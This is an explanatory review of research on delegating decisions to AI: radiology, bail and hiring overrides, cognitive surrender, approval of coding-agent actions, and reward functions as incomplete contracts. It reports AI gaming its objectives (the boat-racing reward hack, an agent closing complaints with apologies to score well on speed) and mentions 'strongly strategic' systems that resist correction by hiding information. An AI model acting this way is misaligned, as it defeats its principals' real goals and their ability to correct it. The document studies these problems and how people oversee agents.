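| With AI, allowing for the overlap | 25% | No follow-up | 60 |
| With AI, ignoring the overlap | 49% | Follow-up | 90 |
| With AI, ignoring the overlap, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 | 37% | Follow-up | 90 |

The radiologist was right without AI, but a calibrated prediction led her to the wrong decision. Even if she had distrusted the system and given its prediction about a quarter of the proper weight, it would still have pushed her over the threshold. In 22.5 percent of the assessments that the researchers analysed, ignoring the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's would have moved the estimate in the opposite direction from correct reasoning. Showing radiologists the AI's prediction made these assessments less accurate.

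### Why the cases go to a radiologist or to AI

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should assess it: the AI alone, a radiologist who sees the prediction, or a radiologist who doesn't. A radiologist's time cost $10 per patient, and the researchers tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI system should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51 percent, and assess most of these without seeing the AI system's prediction.

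Having a radiologist decide with the AI system's prediction is rarely the best option. When the system is confident that the condition is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's estimate, but the system alone is still more accurate and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the system is uncertain, radiologists do better without its prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own evidence perfectly, they should always see it, and the system should decide alone only where involving a radiologist wouldn't be worth the cost. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, involving a radiologist wouldn't be worth the cost in 21 percent of cases, because the radiologist would reach the same decision as the system.

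None of these options captures the gain from using a simple statistical formula to combine the AI's prediction with an estimate that a radiologist made without seeing it. In the same data, the AI alone scores 0.85 and the formula scores 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula does better than 86 percent of the radiologists. Choudhary and colleagues recommend this kind of ensemble, though radiologists might change their estimates if they knew that a formula would adjust them.

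Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, so lack of effort probably isn't the main explanation. Training might help more. CheXpert is an old system that produces only numbers, and the researchers leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI, which a radiologist could ask to explain its reasons.

### Overrides in hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms bought an online test that rates applicants green, yellow or red, using an algorithm that another company had developed from the performance of earlier workers. Managers saw the rating but could still hire the person they preferred.

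The firms wanted workers who would stay, because half left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Once a site introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 percent longer. Managers therefore did better with the test than without it, which is augmentation.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour rating on the test was left without a job. On average, managers made 22 percent of the possible exceptions. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Their workers should have stayed longer if managers made exceptions only when they had learned something in an interview that the test missed. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers did not find that these workers produced more, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher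 productivity.

The researchers' data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The managers who made many exceptions may also have faced weaker applicants, although the researchers tried to allow for this. The study gives good reason to distrust frequent overrides, but it doesn't measure the effect of banning them, because none of the firms hired by the test alone. A firm could also cap exceptions, which would still let managers act on their strongest private information.

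### Overrides by bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared people who can overrule an algorithm with the algorithm alone. They studied a large city in the eastern United States where bail judges see a defendant's risk scores and a recommendation before making their own decision. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, and used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

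On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. The study doesn't show whether those 10 percent achieved synergy, because it didn't measure how well they would have decided without the algorithm.

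These successful judges are hard to recognise in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance than the less successful judges to mental health, drug use and money problems, and less to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

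These percentages depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. Without those estimates, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they made the estimates in several different ways. They also allowed for the chance that some judges were merely lucky.

Judges also have reasons other than accuracy for following an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. The economist Albright found that recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. One possible explanation is that a recommendation shields the judge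 from blame if the defendant commits a crime.

To find its best reviewers, a firm would have to record many of each reviewer's overrides and check later whether they were right. A reviewer whose overrides are right only half the time has about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right, but only about a three in 1,000 chance of getting at least 120 out of 200 right.

### Which views the results support

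| Result | View it supports | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| On average, combinations do worse than the better party | Each decision should go to whichever decides it better | People who know when the AI is wrong, or a task that divides into parts |
| Radiologists gain nothing on average from seeing predictions | Each decision should go to whichever decides it better | Radiologists who learn to allow for the overlap |
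| A formula that combines separate estimates beats the AI system | People and AI should be combined by design | A person with no extra information, or one who adjusts her answers to the formula |
| Managers who overrule the test more often make worse hires | The economics of delegation covers AI | Managers whose exceptions rest on better information |
| Most judges do worse than the algorithm, but a few do better | Each decision should go to whichever decides it better, judged person by person | A wider group of judges who use relevant private information |

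Supporters of combining human and AI judgements can fairly say that most experiments tested a poor design, in which AI advises and a person decides. This design is easy to introduce, but the person has to weigh overlapping evidence in her head. The better designs need more preparation, because the firm has to divide the task or collect enough past cases to calculate a formula.

The economics of delegation fits the hiring study well, since managers there have both private information and preferences or beliefs that can lead them to decide badly. It fits the radiologists less well, because the models of Holmström and of Aghion and Tirole assume that people draw the right conclusions from what they know, and paying radiologists a bonus doesn't teach them to allow for overlap. Economists can add such errors to their models, as Amin and colleagues do. Since people make these errors, not the AI,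 they give little support to the claim that AI systems need a new theory.

These results don't refute the view that people must keep the final decision, because the main argument for that view is about who answers for a decision. But keeping people in charge can make outcomes worse. In the bail study, the judges' overrides led to about 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants released. A court that wants to keep its judges in charge could try to reduce that number by teaching them to overrule the algorithm only for relevant facts it doesn't have, such as a defendant's mental illness or lack of money.

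## How people delegate to AI and how well they check it

The bail judges and hiring managers received a recommendation for every case. Other people, such as the manufacturer's clerk, can choose whether to involve AI. She can work through an invoice herself or pass it to the AI system, and if she passes it on, she can check the answer against the contract or approve the payment without checking. She can go wrong by handing over the wrong invoices or by accepting wrong answers.

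### Choosing which cases to hand over

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied how people choose what to delegate. The peer-reviewed version is *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). In the first experiment, online workers each labelled 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible labels and earning 5 cents for every correct answer. One group worked alone. Another could pass pictures to an image classifier whose accuracy they knew. They didn't see the classifier's answers, but those answers counted as theirs.

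The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the classifier had chosen which pictures to pass to people. It kept a picture if it estimated its chance of being right at 71.7 percent or more, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the answer came from a person in a third group.

| Who labels the pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
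| People, who can pass pictures to AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which can pass pictures to people | 87.0% |

The gain from letting people delegate pictures to the AI system could be due to chance, and they would have done better if they had delegated every picture. The AI system gained 10 points by passing pictures to people, although they were less accurate on average. Even a perfect division of the work would have reached only about 90 percent accuracy.

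A good rule for delegating is to do the task yourself if you are sure of the answer and pass it on if you aren't. But this works only for people who can tell when they know the answer, an ability that Fügener and colleagues call *metaknowledge*. When people were given pictures to label, they delegated the harder ones more often among the easier pictures, but difficulty made no measurable difference among pictures that fewer than 70 percent of people could label.

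A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people only needed to be told when to delegate. Those who made their own choices delegated 13 percent of the pictures, and 74.8 percent of their final answers were correct. Those advised to delegate whenever they weren't fully certain delegated 34 percent, and their accuracy was 76.7 percent. When the software automatically delegated the pictures people weren't fully certain about, accuracy was 77.5 percent. Neither of the last two figures was clearly different from the 77 percent that the AI system achieved alone, so involving people still had no clear benefit. In a later experiment, showing people the correct answer after each picture changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated.

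Under the Uncertainty Principle in the economics of delegation, a principal who knows less about a case should give the agent more freedom. But a manager can't follow that advice if she can't tell which cases she knows little about.

The results favour selective automation, in which the AI system's confidence determines who decides. The classifier had an advantage because its confidence was accurate on average, so Fügener and colleagues repeated the test with blurred pictures, which cut its accuracy to 54 percent. People working alone labelled 48 percent of these pictures correctly. If the classifier chose which pictures to pass to people, their combined accuracy could still reach about 63 percent. Before letting an AI agent choose which decisions to pass on, a firm would need to check that the agent's confidence is as informative as the classifier's.

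### Aversion and appreciation

An older explanation for poor delegation is that people distrust software. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more confidence in it than they did in a person who made the same kind of mistake. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to that from other people on several prediction tasks, and called this *algorithm appreciation*.

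Fügener and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues did not find a general distrust of algorithms. The clerk may rely on the AI system until she sees it misread a contract and then stop using it, even though she would forgive a colleague for the same mistake.

The people labelling photographs showed little aversion to delegating. They delegated more than twice as often once they had learned the rule, and they delegated the pictures they found hardest. When delegation was automatic, people claimed more certainty regardless of how hard the picture was, which may have reflected some resistance. The researchers suggest that some did so to keep the decision for themselves.

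Language models can answer almost any question and give reasons, so people might rely on them more than on a classifier. In the experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the questions. This looks more like appreciation than aversion, but the experiments didn't compare advice from a chatbot with the same advice from a person, so they don't settle the older debate.

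### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, studied what people do with a chatbot's answer. Their three experiments had a total of 1,372 participants and used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a question of this type, a pallet and its wrapping cost €110 together, and the pallet costs €100 more than the wrapping. Many people say that the wrapping costs €10, but it costs €5.

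Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it. When it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them.

The researchers call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that someone adopts the AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a defined task to a tool, as when the clerk adds up an invoice with a calculator. It is an extreme form of automation bias, in which the person no longer works out their own answer to compare with the AI's.

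Accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them can still improve accuracy. Access to the chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong, so average accuracy rises if the chatbot is right in more than 37.5 percent of cases. A clerk who accepts everything from a system that is right 95 percent of the time may have a better record than one who works alone. But she catches none of the system's errors, and catching them is usually the reason for having her check. Her confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

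People who trusted AI more accepted its answers uncritically more often, as did those who scored lower on reasoning tests or enjoyed effortful thinking less. Participants were solving short puzzles with no consequences beyond the experiment, so the size of the effect may be very different at work. The radiologists who assessed chest X-rays made the opposite mistake and gave AI predictions too little weight. One possible reason is that they had trained for years to form their own view of an X-ray, while the people solving puzzles often had no answer of their own they trusted.

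### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A reviewer may also stop looking carefully because the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes this crowding out of effort with a simpler model than that of Athey and colleagues. In the model, a reviewer always finds the right answer if she makes an effort. Otherwise, she relies on the AI system's estimate of the probability that a candidate is good.

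Suppose the effort of checking a candidate matters a fifth as much to her as making a correct decision. She then checks only candidates to whom the system gives a probability between 20 and 80 percent. A better system gives more extreme probabilities, so she checks fewer candidates.

The table gives the results for the case where half the candidates are good. In the model, the system alone makes the wrong choice with probability 0.5ᵃ, where a is its precision. The reviewer's overall error rate is sᵃ, where s, the signal at which she stops checking, satisfies (s/(1 − s))ᵃ⁻¹ = 0.25.

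| Accuracy of the system alone | Candidates she checks | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 89% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Errors first rise and then fall as the system improves. The system does no harm if it is useless, because its user checks everyone, or if it is perfect, because she doesn't need to check.

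Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required strong mathematics. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others each had a system that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or almost 100 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice. The figures below are his estimates for the other 32.

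| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system | Near-perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

Recruiters whose system was 75 percent accurate made slightly more correct decisions than those whose system was 85 percent accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer on a 10-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence, though still borderline (p was about 0.05). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the less accurate system.

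The evidence on effort is stronger, but it differs a little from the theory. Recruiters with the weaker system spent ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, which shows that people take more time when they know a system makes many mistakes. Recruiters with the better system spent about as long as those without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that good AI made them less careful than they would have been on their own. Neither model predicts the extra time with the weaker system, since in both a reviewer without AI already makes the most effort.

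Popular accounts overstate the findings. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's estimates, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be due to chance.

"Asleep" also seems the wrong word for recruiters who rejected a quarter of the recommendations. If they had accepted every recommendation from the 85 percent system, they would have been right about 85 percent of the time instead of 74 percent, so most of their overrides must have been wrong. A firm that could let that system decide alone would have had more accurate decisions than with recruiters using either imperfect system, and deliberately choosing a weaker system would have been a poor remedy. A firm that has to leave the decision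 to recruiters has only weak evidence for choosing the less accurate system.

### Approving what AI agents do

Recruiters judge one recommendation at a time, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve dozens of small actions in an hour, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic has published figures on how users of its programming tool, Claude Code, handle these requests for approval. The company has an interest in showing that people can safely give the tool more freedom.

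The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude work without approving any individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. The share rises to more than 40 percent among experienced users, who also interrupt Claude more often, according to a summary of Anthropic's study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Experienced users seem to switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The change may reflect growing trust. However, the tool asked for approval of every action by default, according to Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so some users may have needed time to change a setting they had never wanted.

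Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they are willing to object to what it plans to do. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

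To test how attentive people are, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

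Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers had refused 6 of the 116 it let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

A programmer protecting her own project might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command. The company made auto mode the default for several types of account that month, so it had a commercial interest in a good result, but the drop from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain as marketing because it compares testers with other testers.

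### How many errors reviewers find

In other recent studies, researchers have planted mistakes in work that requires more thought. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the four-point errors but only 29 percent of the two-point errors.

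In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They often missed these defects while feeling very sure of their results. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The study is small, but it suggests that asking people to look harder won't help if they don't know what to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise AI agents while the agents work, because reviewing the finished output doesn't reliably reveal errors.

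People also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68 percent of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A catch rate of 44 percent therefore doesn't prove that AI has made people careless. To show that, researchers would have to plant the same errors in work that reviewers believe came from a person.

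### Why review weakens as volume grows

AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. Suppose a clerk spends eight hours a day checking invoices and finds a share 1 − e^(−t/4) of the errors when she spends t minutes on each invoice. With 60 invoices a day, she has eight minutes for each and finds 86 percent of the errors. With many more invoices, she has less time for each and finds a much smaller share.

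| Invoices per day | Minutes each | Share of errors found | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 86% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 3.2 | 55% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 33% | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| 600 | 0.8 | 18% | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| 1,200 | 0.4 | 10% | 5.7 | 54.3 |

She can't find more than six errors a day, however many invoices arrive, so almost every additional error gets through. The calculation assumes she stays equally alert all day, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't.

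A more accurate AI system makes fewer errors, which makes checking its work less worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who can check a draft by looking up lines in a financial statement. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, so a full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, while an error that gets through loses 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time on average only if more than 27/600 = 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error.

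The reviewer in the experiment was an AI model, which caught 32 percent of planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. At those rates and with the experiment's costs, a single lookup is worthwhile only when more than about 1.6 percent of drafts contain an error. Below that, a sensible reviewer wouldn't check at all. People may find errors at a different rate, but they face the same choice. Skipping a check may save time that is worth more than catching the errors it would have found, as long as none of them is disastrous.

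### Remedies for weak review

Firms could ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This should make them less likely to accept a wrong answer, but it can also make them ignore a right one. The experts in *EduPanel* had ratings of their own and rarely changed them, even when they recognised whether the AI was right or wrong. They adopted the AI's correct ratings in 16 percent of cases. In earlier experiments that hid the AI's prediction altogether, fact-checkers who decided every case did worse without it, while radiologists did better without it when the AI was uncertain. None of these studies compared answering first with seeing the recommendation first, so they support hiding predictions only for particular kinds of cases.

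*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of an AI agent's work that sets out what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. A firm that measured only speed and satisfaction would not have noticed that accuracy had failed to improve. Short training courses also did little for scientific reviewers. In a trial of 522 reviewers, they found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors at the start, and training improved this only modestly.

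Money and feedback help somewhat. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them whether they were right, accuracy improved, but a faulty chatbot still misled them. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists.

None of these experiments paid people specifically for correct overrides. A firm that paid for every override would encourage the clerk to dispute fair invoices, so it would have to know which overrides were justified. It could plant convincing errors and pay her for finding them. If 3 in every 100 invoices contain a planted error, and checking an invoice always reveals the error but takes effort she values at €1, the reward must exceed €33 per error to make checking worthwhile. Unlike a bonus for overall accuracy, this reward doesn't have to rise as the AI system improves.

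The firm could also have her check fewer invoices but check each one properly. The comparison below uses the earlier assumptions for a day with 300 invoices and 15 errors. In the last row, the 60 invoices the AI system is least certain about contain 10 of the errors.

| What the clerk checks | Errors found |
|---|---|
| All 300, for 1.6 minutes each | 4.9 |
| 60 chosen at random, for 8 minutes each | 2.6 |
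| The 60 the system is least sure of, for 8 minutes each | 8.6 |

A random audit finds the fewest errors, but the firm can use it to estimate how many errors there are, including those the system makes when it is confident. Checking the uncertain cases finds the most errors, provided the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The firm could combine the two by giving a reviewer mostly uncertain cases and a few random ones. The photograph experiments support using the AI's confidence to choose which cases people see, although that result came from a calculation made after people had labelled the pictures. The experiments on weak review did not test random audits.

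Replacing the reviewer with software had the largest measured effect, in Anthropic's test of its own product. It also shifts authority to a classifier, which decides which actions go ahead under auto mode, but the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to step in. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, such as those to systems that customers depend on. People might pay more attention to each request if they had fewer to approve, though even early in a session the testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands.

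## Whether an AI system behaves like the agent in delegation theory

How much checking an AI system needs depends on what it would do if nobody checked. The agent in delegation theory would drift towards whatever suited her, because she has private interests, dislikes effort, and behaves differently when the rewards change. The manufacturer's clerk fits this description, since she wants to clear her in-tray by five o'clock, finds contracts tiring to read, and might read more of them for a bonus. If an AI system has none of these traits, much of the theory's advice addresses a problem the firm doesn't have, but if it has similar traits for different reasons, the firm may need different remedies.

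### Objectives as incomplete contracts

An AI system can behave like an agent with private interests even though its aims come from its designers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) accepts that the two sides share a goal in principle, but the system pursues the goal as the designers stated it, often as a *reward function*, a rule that scores each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to collect points by circling the targets without finishing the race. The system did not benefit from the points, but its designers had the same problem as an employer whose salesman pursues commission instead of good customers.

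Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat a reward function as a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists have long explained why people almost never write one, and most of the reasons they give also apply to AI.

| Reason | In a supply contract | In an AI system's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of everything | The parties don't foresee a fuel crisis | The designers don't foresee a boat going round in circles |
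| Detail is expensive | The lawyers stop drafting | The engineers stop specifying cases |
| Some things are hard to verify | A court can't tell whether the supplier did its best | No known training method captures the quality that the designers want |
| Better information comes later | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the objective |

On this view, faulty objectives are normal, and designers should look for the best incomplete one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system *weakly strategic* if it pursues a stated objective that differs from what people want. A *strongly strategic* system would also resist correction, for example by hiding information to prevent people from changing its objective. In 2018, they considered strongly strategic systems speculative. A weakly strategic system is enough to create a conflict of interest, even though it has no self-interest.

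Hadfield and Koh point out that people use shared norms to fill gaps in their instructions. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks round it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. The worker knows her contract has *implied terms*, which come from law and custom. If she broke the vase, she might lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it.

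The robot in the example lacks both the worker's knowledge of the norm and the worker's reason to respect it. A current language model could easily explain why nobody should break the vase, so the gap in knowledge is narrower than it was in 2018. But the model may not act on that knowledge, because it lacks the worker's reasons for doing so.

A list of norms wouldn't solve the problem either. Knocking over the vase could be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, but it could still be wrong if the patients considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead propose research on AI systems that can work out which terms a particular community would consider implied. They don't offer a working system.

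### An instruction to resolve complaints quickly

Suppose the manufacturer tells an AI agent to resolve complaints quickly and scores it on the average time it takes to close one. The agent has 100 complaints. In 60 of them, the customer deserves a €50 refund, and half of those customers will leave if they don't get it. Each customer who leaves costs the firm €200 in lost profit.

| What the AI agent does | Time per complaint | Refunds | Lost profit | Total cost |
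|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates, then refunds those who deserve it | 2 days | €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 |
| Refunds everyone at once | 1 minute | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Apologises and closes the complaint | 1 minute | €0 | €6,000 | €6,000 |

A clerk would understand that "resolve" means dealing with the customer's problem, and that the firm doesn't want to give money away. The score reflects neither point. It ranks the best option last and the other two as equal.

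Suppose the AI agent refunds everyone, so the finance director bans any refund that hasn't been investigated. Her rule is sensible, but the instruction still lets the AI agent close each complaint in a minute by apologising. The AI agent switches to apologies, and the firm's total cost rises from €5,000 to €6,000.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a remedy from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on agents with several tasks. A school that pays teachers for test scores encourages them to neglect skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a firm that can't measure quality well should put less weight on speed, even if it can measure speed perfectly.

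For example, the manufacturer could survey its customers and add 10 points to the AI agent's score for each satisfied reply. Suppose a fifth of customers reply, an investigation satisfies 60 percent of them, and an apology satisfies none. An investigation takes two days and earns an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 points, so the AI agent scores higher by investigating only if the manufacturer deducts less than 0.6 points for each day of delay.

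A more ambitious remedy is based on the economists' idea of selling the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of choices that no contract covers. For an AI system, the objective would include the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network could also earn reward for the network's growth and lose it for bad publicity. An AI agent that minimised the total cost in the table would investigate every complaint. But the firm would first have to know that a lost customer costs €200, and it would have to build that objective into the system. Most firms buy a finished model and can only write instructions for it.

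### What the developer has already decided

When a firm adopts an AI model, it also takes on the tendencies that the developer's training gave the model. *Behavioural feasible set* calls this arrangement "stacked delegation", because the firm delegates to a system whose limits another company has set. The firm can choose a supplier, write prompts and design the workflow, but it can't change the model's training unless it runs its own model.

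The study tested how far a firm can move a model's recommendations. It used 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, tests on a food product show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The firm can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop until it finds the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a reminder of duties to shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competition from rivals. This produced 4,000 answers per model.

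One model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, was tested in two versions, before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. A *reversal* occurs when a model chooses the cautious option at least half the time with neutral wording but less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it leaned towards caution | Reversals under pressure |
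|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after this training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The effect of pressure varied by supplier. In dilemmas about harm to outsiders, it reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78 percent of cases and Claude's in 11 percent. Neither model reversed any recommendation on physical safety or honesty.

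A firm can estimate in advance how fixed a recommendation is. If a model chooses the cautious option with probability p under neutral wording, the smallest change that would make it indifferent is

½ × ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals 0.51 when p is 90 percent, 1.61 when p is 99 percent and 2.76 when p is 99.9 percent. The developer's training limits how far the model can move. The firm can't see that limit, but it can estimate p by asking the model the same question many times. For the trained version of Llama, pressure reversed the model's choice in 4 of the 10 dilemmas where the required change was less than 1, and in none of the 9 where it was greater.

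These results show that a developer's training can make some recommendations hard to change, but they probably exaggerate how much a firm loses. Before its extra training, Llama chose the cautious option only 58 percent of the time on average in the dilemmas that counted, so it took little to change its choice. Some of its flexibility was just the lack of a consistent preference. The prompts were also short by design, so the experiment doesn't support the study's stronger claim that better prompting can't solve the problem. A food company may also want an adviser that won't recommend ignoring rising contamination because money is tight.

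The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as caution. The two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the extra training, the model put shareholders first in 69 percent of its answers and customers first in 8 percent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28 percent and customers first in 42 percent. The rankings were about as lopsided as before but favoured different groups. A firm that asks such a model where to cut costs gets an answer that depends partly on priorities the firm didn't choose, and these may change again with the next update.

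A human employee also arrives with values that her employer didn't choose. But the employer can interview many candidates, and even those from the same school will differ. A firm that wants a leading AI model has only a few suppliers, and every copy of a given model has the same priorities.

### Dishonest instructions

Delegation theory usually assumes that misconduct starts with the agent. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the principal wants to cheat and the agent may or may not go along.

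In their first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and received one cent for each point reported, so a six was worth six cents whether or not they had rolled it. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
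- **Goals:** they set a seven-step dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out what they are asking for. Someone who uses rules to cheat has to write down the lie, for example that the program should report a six when the die shows a two, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the program should earn it. A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

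The 15 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, and someone who chose the middle may have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as a lie. However, the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, so the definition of honesty doesn't explain the whole difference.

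Firms usually give AI agents goals that leave the method open, such as "resolve complaints quickly" or "keep costs down". A manager who would never tell a clerk to ignore deserving customers can set a target that leads an AI agent to ignore them, and can truthfully say that she didn't ask for it.

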